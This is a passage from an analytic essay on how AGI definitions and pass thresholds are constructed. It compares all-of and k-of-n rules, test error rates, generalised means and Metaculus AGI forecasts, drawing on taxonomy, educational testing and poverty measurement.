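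Whether long-term memory is one ability or two is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have changed their answer. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities*, a study of a set of intelligence tests, lists long-term storage and retrieval as one of about ten broad abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* explains that the theory behind these tests now separates learning efficiency from retrieval fluency because evidence suggested they were distinct. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* supports separating retrieval fluency but raises doubts about how well the tests measure learning efficiency.

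Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have reasonable grounds for using two domains, though weaker for storage than for retrieval. Their retrieval domain is also broader than human fluency, with six points for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil, and four for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-5's four points all came from fluency. Someone could argue for a third criterion on the same basis, and evidence about human memory wouldn't show whether adding one made sense for AI.

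The split also affects an average. If storage and retrieval were one domain, and GPT-5's score in it were the average of its two current scores, GPT-5 would get 55 out of 90 across nine equally weighted domains, or 61%. That is four percentage points more than it gets with ten domains, from the same test results.

A drafter can check for this before publishing a list by merging the criteria that look most alike, splitting the ones that look broadest, and seeing whether any verdict changes. If one does, the drafter has to defend how the list divides abilities as well as its choice of abilities. Someone could also pad a list deliberately, but the problem in Elm's case can arise without bad intentions.

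### Measures, missing data and where to cut

R and S have none of the listed features in common, but they joined at 67% because both lack the same four. Many biologists thought it strange to count shared absences as similarity, since a worm and an oak tree both lack feathers. The Jaccard coefficient, an older measure, ignores shared absences and divides the number of features two organisms share by the number that at least one of them has.

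With this measure, P and Q still join first, at 80%. R and S have a similarity of zero, and R instead joins P and Q at 10% because it shares the purple pigment with P. Using the same observations, cutting each tree into two groups puts P with Q and R with S under the first measure, but puts P, Q and R together and leaves S alone under the second.

In *A General Coefficient of Similarity* (1971), the statistician John Gower put many of these measures into one formula. The similarity between organisms $i$ and $j$ is

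$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k s_{ijk}}{\sum_k \delta_{ijk}},$$

where $s_{ijk}$ is the score for how well they agree on character $k$, and $\delta_{ijk}$ is 1 if the two can be compared on that character and 0 if they can't. A biologist who treats shared absences as agreements gets the first tree, while one who treats them as impossible to compare gets the second. Missing information also drops out of the average, so a gap in the records doesn't count as a difference.

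AGI scores involve the same decision. An evaluator who decided that the visual and auditory tests don't apply to a text-only model like GPT-4 would leave out both domains and report 27 out of 80, or 34%, instead of 27%. Scoring those tests as zero seems right if the threshold is about matching a person, but a zero would be wrong for a test that the evaluator couldn't run, perhaps because the developer had restricted access. A definition should therefore specify how to treat an ability that a system lacks, one that doesn't apply to it, and one that nobody has tested.

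The data also don't determine the level at which to cut the tree. In the first tree, a cut at 75% gives three groups, and any cut between 17% and 67% gives the same two. The exact level hardly matters when there is a wide gap like this, but if organisms lie at every level of similarity, moving the cut slightly will change the groups. Microbiologists who group bacteria by their genetic sequences often use a similarity of 97% by convention.

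A pass mark for AGI would likewise be easy to defend if every system scored either below 40% or above 90%. Gradual improvement makes this unlikely, because successive models will tend to score between the two. A drafter can still choose a number for convenience, as long as nobody treats a system just above it as different in kind from one just below.

### What makes a group real

The most serious objection was that overall similarity, however carefully measured, doesn't make a group of organisms real. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that members of a group resemble one another because they share ancestors, so similarity is only evidence of membership. Identical twins look alike because they came from the same fertilised egg, but strangers who look alike aren't twins.

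The philosopher David Hull doubted that biologists could choose and compare characters without relying on theory. A biologist who records "has wings" for both a bat and a beetle must decide whether the wings are the same character, which depends on how they evolved. Sneath acknowledged that the 1963 book had glossed over this problem, which biologists call homology, and said that the 1973 book discussed it in detail.

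Cladists, who followed the entomologist Willi Hennig, accepted only groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. They counted a feature as evidence for a group only if it first appeared in that ancestor. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than a sparrow but is more closely related to the sparrow, so a tree based on overall similarity could easily misplace it.

*Well-Structured Biology* (Sterner, 2014) describes twentieth-century disputes about classification as centered on the place of evolutionary theory. Some biologists thought the theory was central to their method, while others thought they needed a starting point independent of it to study evolution. The cladists largely won on the question of what a classification should represent, but the computing methods of numerical taxonomy stayed in use. Biologists still use some similarity-based methods to build evolutionary trees,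 and clustering spread well beyond biology. Sneath reported in 1986 that computer identification was becoming the norm in microbiology's diagnostic instruments.

Once biologists have classified organisms into groups, they usually need only a few characters to identify which group a new specimen belongs to. People drafting definitions of AGI are trying to write the identification test first, without an established group of generally intelligent AI systems to check a short list against. This is a reason to keep the list provisional and to record more about each system than the list requires.

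The cladists' answer doesn't carry over to AGI, because two systems with the same abilities could do the same work, or the same harm, even if their developers built them in unrelated ways. But Mayr's point has a counterpart in AGI, since a list of abilities doesn't explain what holds them together. Reynolds thinks general intelligence consists of abilities plus whatever keeps them together, and so would require evidence that a system's abilities persist across sessions and under stress. If a system scored 70% on reasoning one day and 30% on similar problems the next, the first score would be weak evidence of its general ability.

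Sokal also argued that a classification based on many properties can be useful for many purposes but is unlikely to be the best for any one of them. A classification based on a few properties may be ideal for one purpose and poor for the rest. This is another reason to give a safety trigger its own short list.

### Whether points in different domains are worth the same

Numerical taxonomists mostly compared characters by agreement, so they could avoid asking how much fermenting glucose should count relative to swimming. AGI scores raise that question because they add up points from different domains. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that putting a legal score and a mathematical score on the same scale from zero to one doesn't show that a gain of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement in both.

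Equal weights don't fix this, because a domain in which systems differ widely separates their totals more than one in which they all score about the same. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by 30 points. Reasoning contributed seven of these, and mathematics and auditory processing six each, so three of the ten equally weighted domains accounted for almost two-thirds of the reported progress. General knowledge contributed one point, because GPT-4 already had eight out of ten, and the two memory domains and speed contributed nothing.

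A k-of-n rule avoids adding the points, but it still counts the criteria as interchangeable, and each cutoff depends on a judgment about how much of an ability is enough. A cutoff of 7 out of 10 might be easy to reach in one domain and close to expert level in another. One remedy is to set every cutoff using the same group of people, for example at the score that half of them reach. That gives the cutoffs a common meaning, but it doesn't show that the abilities are equally important.

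### Why more domains may not show more generality

Reynolds says that adding domains to a definition of general AI widens what the tests cover, but doesn't let us infer more from the score about tasks outside the tests.

The argument comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date, so we can't tell from the observations alone which one is right.

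A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have general ability, or it may have a set of narrower abilities that depend on familiar question formats, material similar to its training data, short tasks, or not having to deal with users and tools. Both explanations predict these passes, and both would also predict passes on chemistry and history tests if the drafter added them in the same format. Correlation between scores in different domains is better evidence of general ability than the number of domains passed, though Reynolds doesn't think it establishes unlimited reach either.

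Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on authoritative databases. The vendors had inferred how the tools would behave from how they were built, without testing that inference. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

Tests designed for people can also fail to work on AI systems. Reynolds describes a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour in matched tasks. The two rankings differed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result may not apply to tests of memory or reasoning, but it is a reason to check whether those tests are valid for language models.

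An overall score can also stay the same when the answers change. In one dataset that Reynolds discusses, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the results across 32 pairings of model and benchmark. The median change in the overall score was under one percentage point. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points in the median comparison, but gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. An evaluator who kept only the averages would have concluded that the extra text made almost no difference.

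Reynolds recommends varying the conditions that might explain a success, or sampling the tasks that the claim is about. A test of legal reasoning, for example, could replace some of the supplied documents with a live search, insert irrelevant cases, or set a task that takes several days. If the system still passes, the narrower explanations for its success become less likely. Testing it on another ten subjects in the original format could not have that effect.

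## Choosing the rule and its arithmetic

A drafter who has chosen ten criteria still has to decide how many of them a system must meet. Lowering the requirement from all ten to at least eight can raise the same system's chance of passing from 35% to 93%.

### Ten criteria at 90% each

Suppose a forecaster gives next year's best system a probability $p$ of meeting each of $n$ criteria. Suppose also that the criteria are independent, so finding out that the system met one of them wouldn't change the odds for the rest. The chance of passing an all-of rule is then

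$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n.$$

For a k-of-n rule, the forecaster adds up the chances of meeting exactly $k$ criteria, exactly $k+1$, and so on up to $n$:

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j},$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to pick which $j$ criteria the system meets. With ten criteria at 90% each, the terms are:

- all ten: $0.9^{10} = 0.349$
- exactly nine: $10 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1 = 0.387$
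- exactly eight: $45 \times 0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.194$

The first term is the 35% for the all-of rule, and the three together make the 93% for eight of ten.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All ten | At least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Longer lists widen the gap between the two rules. With twenty criteria, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them falls to 12%, while the chance of meeting at least sixteen, still four-fifths of the list, is 96%.

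Abilities often improve together, though. In the extreme case, a system meets either all ten criteria or none, so both rules have a 90% chance of being satisfied and the choice between them doesn't matter. The choice also matters little in a less extreme case. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a breakthrough that gives the system all ten abilities, and that without it the system has a 50% chance of gaining each ability independently. Each criterion still has a 90% chance overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), while the chance of meeting all ten is 80% and the chance of meeting at least eight is 81%. A forecaster who has a good estimate for every criterion but doesn't know how closely they are linked therefore knows very little about when an all-of rule will be satisfied.

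### When the tests make mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that test results are correct. Suppose instead that a system has all ten abilities, but each test has an independent 5% chance of failing to detect the ability it measures. The system passes the all-of rule only if all ten tests are correct, which happens $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the time. Under an eight-of-ten rule, it can still pass if two tests miss, so it passes 99% of the time.

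The opposite mistake is to credit a system with an ability it lacks. Suppose this also happens 5% of the time, and consider a system with seven real abilities. It can reach eight only if the false passes outnumber the misses:

- No misses among the seven ($0.95^7 = 0.698$) and at least one false pass among the other three ($1 - 0.95^3 = 0.143$) has a probability of 0.100.
- One miss (0.257) and at least two false passes (0.007) adds 0.002.

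The chance of passing any other way is negligible, so the system wrongly passes about 10% of the time. To pass the all-of rule, it would need seven correct results and three false passes, which has a probability of about one in 11,000.

| Abilities the system really has | Passes "all ten" | Passes "at least eight" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 9 | 3% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 10% |

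The comparison between 60% and 99% makes the eight-of-ten rule look more reliable than it is, because a system with all ten abilities has two to spare. A system with exactly eight abilities passes only 69% of the time. Both rules are unreliable for systems that only just qualify, and under the all-of rule that includes every qualifying system, because none can have abilities to spare.

The number of wrong passes depends on which systems take the tests. Suppose there are a hundred systems, five with all ten abilities and ninety-five with seven. The eight-of-ten rule passes nearly all of the five, but also nine or ten of the others, so about two-thirds of the systems it passes lack three of the abilities. The all-of rule passes three of the five and almost certainly none of the rest. If qualifying systems are rare and a false declaration would do serious harm, missing two of the five may be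 acceptable.

A safety trigger that goes off when a system shows any one of ten dangerous capabilities has the reverse problem. With the same 5% error rate, a harmless system sets it off 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), while a system with one dangerous capability fails to set it off only 3% of the time. Running a second test to confirm each alarm would cut the false alarm rate to about 2.5%, but a system with one dangerous capability would then fail to set off the trigger nearly 10% of the time.

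All of these figures depend on the tests failing independently. A bug in the software that runs the tests could spoil all ten at once, and then both rules would fail.

### Pass rules for students

Universities face the same choice. Researchers in educational testing call an all-of rule conjunctive, and they have studied how often it gives the wrong result compared with an average. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, simulated first-year students so that their true ability in each course was known, which it never is for real students. The simulated grades ran from 1 to 10 and followed patterns in real psychology courses at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The simulations covered 144 combinations of the number of courses, the correlation between grades, the accuracy of the exams and the number of retakes allowed.

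The university's own rule was a compromise that required students to have an average of 6, with no grade below 4. The table compares this rule with looser and stricter versions, averaged over all the conditions.

| Rule | Share of qualified students who failed | Share of unqualified students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 6 | 3% | 55% |
| Average of 6, nothing below 3 | 6% | 48% |
| Average of 6, nothing below 4 | 12% | 41% |
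| Average of 6, nothing below 5 | 25% | 29% |
| At least 6 in every course | 37% | 14% |

Raising the floor reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A student is "qualified" here if their true abilities would satisfy the rule in that row, so the figures measure how often noise changes the verdict, not which rule picks out the better students.

Neither the plain average nor the all-of rule made fewer errors in every case. With a required grade of 5.5, the plain average misjudged 6% of students and the all-of rule 24%. At 6.5, the figures were 23% and 10%. Most mistakes involve students near a cutoff, and the average student's true grade was close to 6.5, so requiring an average of 6.5 placed many students near the cutoff. Someone drafting an AGI threshold should check where current systems cluster before picking a pass mark.

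A floor much lower than the required average seems a sensible compromise for AGI too. In the four-ability example, a floor of 60 with a required average of 70 would admit Alder and Cedar, which narrowly missed two cutoffs, but reject Birch, which had almost no memory. None of the three original rules gave that result.

People often defend averages by saying that errors on separate tests cancel out. Yocarini, citing Haladyna and Hess, points out that this argument assumes the tests correlate strongly. When correlations are low, the average is less trustworthy and the choice of rule matters more. Yocarini also found support for Chester's (2003) conclusion that the choice of measures matters as much as how they are combined. The results in Douglas's 2007 dissertation, *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, were more favorable to averages. A rule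 based on the total score did consistently well in almost all conditions.

### Retaking the failed tests

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly accurate by itself, but the combined verdict was much less so, with a kappa of 0.49 against the students' true standing, as estimated by a statistical model. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) The kappa was low partly because only seven students failed any exam, so passing everybody could have produced almost as much agreement.

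Students could retake each exam twice. Möltner and colleagues calculated that, with those retakes, only about half of the students who fell short of the minimum requirements would fail. The calculation assumes that nobody learns between attempts. That assumption is unrealistic for students who study before a retake, but it fits an AI model that a developer runs again without changing it.

The same thing happens with the ten AGI criteria. In the second row of this table, the evaluator allows one more attempt at each failed test and keeps the better result. In the third row, the evaluator runs every test three times, including the ones the system passed, and takes the majority result.

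| Procedure | System with ten abilities passes "all ten" | System with nine passes "all ten" | System with seven passes "at least eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 3% | 10% |
| Second attempt at failed tests | 98% | 10% | 26% |
| Majority of three attempts | 93% | 1% | 2% |

Retrying only the failed tests helps systems that deserve to pass, but it also gives every system a second chance to pass tests for abilities it lacks. This is a bigger problem for the eight-of-ten rule, since a system with seven abilities needs only one false pass. Yocarini similarly found that retakes prevented wrongful failures most under the all-of rule and increased wrongful passes most under the rules that allowed compensation.

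Running every test three times reduces both kinds of error, so a drafter who has the resources should write the repeat runs into the threshold. Each run needs new questions, because a model that gets an ambiguous question wrong will probably get it wrong again.

### A strict definition with a more forgiving test

Yocarini also recounts a 1962 result by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Even if the aim is to pass only people whose true ability clears every cutoff, letting a high score on one imperfect test partly make up for a low score on another gives better decisions than applying each cutoff separately.

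An evaluator should be more forgiving of a borderline result when the other results are decisive. Suppose a score right at the cutoff means an even chance that the system has the ability. Two such scores on unrelated tests leave a 25% chance that it has both abilities. If one score is far above its cutoff and the other is right at it, the chance is nearly 50%.

A definition of AGI can therefore require all ten abilities without requiring ten passes. The evaluator can instead estimate how likely the system is to have all ten, given the results. Suppose that before testing, the system was equally likely to have all ten or to lack exactly one. With the 5% error rates, passing all ten tests raises the chance that it has all ten abilities from 50% to 95%, while exactly one failure lowers it to 34%.

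These probabilities can go into the earlier calculation about early and late verdicts. A system with one failure meets the 10% threshold used when late verdicts do more harm, but only a system with no failures meets the 90% threshold used when early verdicts do more harm. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the starting odds, and the parties to a contract would probably argue about them.

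### Poverty as a k-of-n rule

Economists have worked out much of the theory of k-of-n rules in order to count the poor. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) uses two kinds of cutoff. Each dimension, such as income or schooling, has its own cutoff, and a person below it is deprived in that dimension. The second kind is the minimum number of deprivations, $k$, for a person to count as poor.

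They applied this to 19,752 Indonesian adults and three dimensions: household spending, body mass index and years of schooling. 30.1% were deprived in spending, 17.5% in body mass and 36.4% in schooling. The last column shows how many people would have one, two or three deprivations at these rates if the deprivations were independent.

| Deprived in at least | Actual share | Share if independent |
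|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 57.7% | 63.3% |
| Two dimensions | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| All three | 3.9% | 1.9% |

The poverty rate ranges from 4% to 58%, depending on $k$. Twice as many people have all three deprivations as would if the deprivations were independent. An AGI forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of meeting each requirement will probably underestimate the chance of meeting them all, because the requirements are likely to be correlated too.

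Because this method counts shortfalls, it reverses which rule is strict and which is lenient. Under the "any deprivation" rule, a person counts as not poor only if they are above all three lines, so an any-of rule for being poor is an all-of rule for not being poor. Alkire and Foster object that this rule labels too many people as poor when the list is long, because a single shortfall may have nothing to do with poverty. Requiring every deprivation leaves out a healthy person who is deprived in everything else. *Counting Approaches*, a chapter on measures of this kind, notes that they mostly use "any" or a rule in between, and rarely "all".

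Alkire and Foster suggest several grounds for choosing $k$. If every dimension is a human right, being deprived in any one should count as poverty. If evidence shows that people who have six of the things on the list tend not to care about a seventh, lacking only one shouldn't count. A government with money to help a tenth of the population could pick the $k$ that identifies about a tenth as poor. This last approach would suit a regulator that can supervise only a few developers, but it wouldn't show whether their systems are general.

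Whatever the grounds for choosing $k$, they recommend checking nearby values. In their American data, at every $k$ from one to four, measured poverty was highest among Hispanic adults, followed by African-American adults, and lowest among white adults. An AGI verdict that holds at seven, eight and nine criteria out of ten deserves more confidence than one that holds only at eight.

Counting also avoids some of the problems with adding scores from different domains. If a developer rescales a test so that a score of 70 becomes 85, and moves the cutoff to match, every system stays on the same side of the cutoff, so the count doesn't change even though an average would.

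### Making one criterion compulsory

Weights can turn an ordinary count into a rule with a core criterion. In a second version of the Indonesian example, Alkire and Foster gave spending a weight of 1.5 and the other two dimensions 0.75 each. With a cutoff of 1.5, people are poor if they are deprived in spending or in both of the other dimensions, which covers 34.6% of adults. With a cutoff of 2.25, they must be deprived in spending and at least one other dimension to count as poor, and the share falls to 18.0%.

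A criterion is core whenever the weights of all the others add up to less than the pass mark. A drafter who wants to require long-term memory and any seven of nine other abilities can give memory three points and the others one each, and set the pass mark at ten. A system with all nine other abilities but no long-term memory would then fail with nine points.

If each criterion has an independent 90% chance, that rule has an 85% chance of being satisfied:

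$$0.9 \times P(\text{at least 7 of 9}) = 0.9 \times 0.947 = 0.852.$$

This is much closer to the 93% for any eight of ten than to the 35% for all ten. Even with five core criteria and any three of the other five, the chance is 59%. Making a few abilities compulsory lowers the chance far less than requiring all ten.

A mistake on the core test is harder to recover from, however. With the 5% miss rate, a system with all ten abilities passes 94% of the time, compared with 99% when no criterion is core. Most of the failures come from the memory test, so that is the test to repeat if the evaluator can repeat only one.

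### Averages that punish weak spots

The generalised mean is a family of averages in which the drafter can adjust how far strengths make up for weaknesses. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ and an exponent $p$ (no relation to the probability above), it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. As $p$ approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the $n$th root. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls further the result approaches the lowest score. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while a system that scores 50 on both gets 50 from all three.

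*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, applies this to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. Instead of picking one exponent, Fourati plots $M_p$ for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and takes the area under the curve, divided by the width of the range:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

The result is the average height of the curve. If a system's scores are all equal, the curve is flat and the result is their ordinary average. Uneven scores lower the left side of the curve.

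| Model | Arithmetic ($p=1$) | $p=0.5$ | Geometric ($p=0$) | Harmonic ($p=-1$) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Fourati holds that the weakest abilities limit the rest, and argues that the ordinary average therefore overstates progress. But the number 24 depends heavily on how the formula handles zeros.

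GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. The published figures fit a constant of one millionth of full marks. Recalculating with that constant and the domain scores that add up to 57% gives an area of 23%. A constant of one hundredth, which is still a very low score for memory, gives 36%. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58% and its area from 23% to 48%. Two more points would have raised the area only to 54%.

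So the measure mostly reflects whether any domain is at zero, and much less how uneven the others are. Fourati's second test supports this reading. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 23% on each of the test's seventeen benchmarks, and the model's area is 67%, only five points below its ordinary average, which works out at 72%.

Fourati suggests that 24% is an upper bound because the domain scores are themselves averages that hide gaps, but this suggestion has the same problem. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean because it scored zero on adaptation, which is worth one of the ten points. If the constant that stands in for zero were 0.01, the score would fall only to 48%.

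The range of $p$ is also a choice. Fourati picks −1 to 1 because lower exponents push any uneven system's score close to zero and higher ones hide serious gaps. For GPT-5, nearly all the area under the curve comes from positive values of $p$. Averaging over 0 to 1 gives about 45%, while averaging over −1 to 0 gives about 1%. Starting the range at −3 instead of −1 would cut the headline figure to 12%.

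As outside support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This evidence is weak because it involves only two models, and because the share of puzzles a model solves isn't on the same scale as a mean over ten abilities, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Gemini 3 Pro's scores also differ, at 31% on ARC-AGI-2 and 67% on the area measure, although that area comes from a different set of tests.

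A single generalised mean with a stated pass mark may be more useful to a drafter than the area. With ten domains, an ordinary average of 90% is possible even if one domain scores zero. A geometric mean of 90% requires at least $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, in every domain, because the weakest score is lowest when the other nine are perfect. A harmonic mean of 90% requires at least 47%. Neither needs a constant to handle zero scores, because a system with a zero fails. At the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require, the result is the same for every exponent.

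## When each rule says the threshold is crossed

Suppose AI systems first meet the four criteria on a list in 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2034, and newer systems keep the abilities of older ones. They then cross an "any three" threshold in 2026 and an "all four" threshold in 2034. If the dates, in order, are $t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_n$, AI systems cross a k-of-n threshold at $t_k$, the k-th earliest date, and an all-of threshold at $t_n$, the last.

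Each threshold depends on only one of these dates. If the fourth ability arrives in 2044 instead of 2034, "all four" is met ten years later and "any three" is unaffected. Faster progress on the three easier abilities would not cause "all four" to be met any sooner.

Forecasts for an all-of threshold can be checked against forecasts for its individual criteria. The chance that systems will have met every criterion by a given year can't be higher than the chance for the least likely one, however closely the criteria are linked. The median forecast for the threshold, the date by which it has an even chance of being crossed, therefore can't be earlier than the latest median for any single criterion, and it is usually later. If four independent criteria each have a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four will be met by then is about 6%.

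### Waiting for one Atari game

Metaculus has an easier and a harder question about AGI, and both use all-of rules. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has been open since January 2020. Its four criteria, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists alongside those of the harder question, require a single system to:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
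- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

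In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four criteria as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 (2020) with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test, which left only the 1984 game. By his count, "any two" would have been met in 2023 and "any three" in 2025. "All four" still hadn't been met on 26 October 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. If that forecast is right, the game will put "all four" about two and a half years after "any three".

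Mollick counted generously, because he combined the results of three models and the question requires a single one, although a newer model would probably pass the older tests too. The 2020 date for the Winograd schemas is also too early, since OpenAI reported about 78% in its GPT-3 paper on WinoGrande, the question's example set. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is hard to check, because developers rarely publish what they train on.

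The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which. Its silver prize offered $25,000 for the first program judges couldn't distinguish from a human, but nobody won it. In 2019 the organisers dropped the judging panel and the human competitors, and the contest had ended by 2020, the year the Metaculus question opened.

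The criterion asks for a test "of the type" that would win the Loebner Prize, so it still applies though the prize has ended, but no scheduled event can now settle it. Metaculus administrators have said they take it to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. In GPT-4.5's best-known result, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. From 2010, Loebner judges had 25 minutes. Anyone who thinks five minutes is too short would count two criteria as met instead of three, and "any three" would then not be met until a system passed a longer test.

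Under the question's wording, as Our World in Data (2023) reproduced it, either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the system's developers counts as proof. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system, even if the vote comes much later.

This backdating explains why the October 2026 forecast had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. Forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced, though some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody had updated.

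Surprisingly, the median has also moved later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 2026 in February 2025. By June 2026 it had slipped to 2028, before returning to 2027 in October. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) describes a post in which Mollick pointed out that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out. AI had obviously improved in the meantime, but improvements elsewhere don't help if nobody tries to make a general-purpose model play Montezuma's Revenge, and developers have little commercial reason to try.

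People using looser standards had already concluded that the threshold was crossed. Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He acknowledged that Metaculus's criteria were stricter.

### The harder question isn't a longer version of the easier one

The question about the first "general" AI system also has four criteria, whose wording Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and are told to unmask the machine. It must also have the robotic ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions. Finally, it must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and score highly on a set of programming problems.

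The MMLU criterion is an average across 57 subjects, so a system could score 34% on one subject and still reach 90% by averaging 91% on the other 56.

Forecasters expect this question to resolve later, but the gap has narrowed.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" | Median for "general" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
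| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The rules don't guarantee this order. Montezuma's Revenge isn't on the harder list, so a system could assemble the Ferrari and pass the long Turing test without playing the game. Metaculus would then recognize a general AI system before a weakly general one. The October forecasts leave some room for this, since the upper quartile for the weak question (November 2029) is later than the lower quartile for the general one (March 2028). A drafter who wants two levels of AGI can guarantee their order by including every lower-level criterion on the higher list, with cutoffs at least as strict.

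An "any three" version of the harder question wouldn't need a robot. The date it was met would probably depend on the two-hour Turing test, since the other two criteria are written tests of the kind language models have improved at fastest.

### A bet that two milestones could lose

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu challenged a claim that dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026. The other side would win once any two had occurred, so this was a two-of-seven rule.

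Barnett later went through the list and criticised almost every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Guessing gets 25%, so 80% needn't show high competence | Met, by one count |
| A training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have got there in time | Depends on cost estimates |
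| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its tests | Met, by one count |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An expert may have exaggerated how hard this is | Met in July |
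| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breakages, at close to human speed | Still probably a good prediction | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime | Not met |

The date of the olympiad result is the easiest to establish. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score, in 2025. With MATH, that makes two milestones by July 2025, so the bet would have been lost by then.

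Both men conceded before then, Barnett on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. Barnett thought he would probably lose but didn't think he had lost yet.

Predicting that "no more than one of seven" milestones will occur is riskier than it sounds. If the milestones are independent and each has only a 23% chance of occurring, there is an even chance that at least two will. Links between them would have made the prediction safer. If all seven occur together or not at all, the chance of at least two is just 23%. Correlation makes an all-of threshold more likely to be crossed, but it can make a two-of-seven threshold less likely to be crossed.

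The terms of a bet can also mislead readers about what the bettor expects. Barnett and Besiroglu made a second bet on the same list with a deadline of 2030, staking $500 against $1,500. Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose it, but at those stakes he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

#### The easiest items decided it

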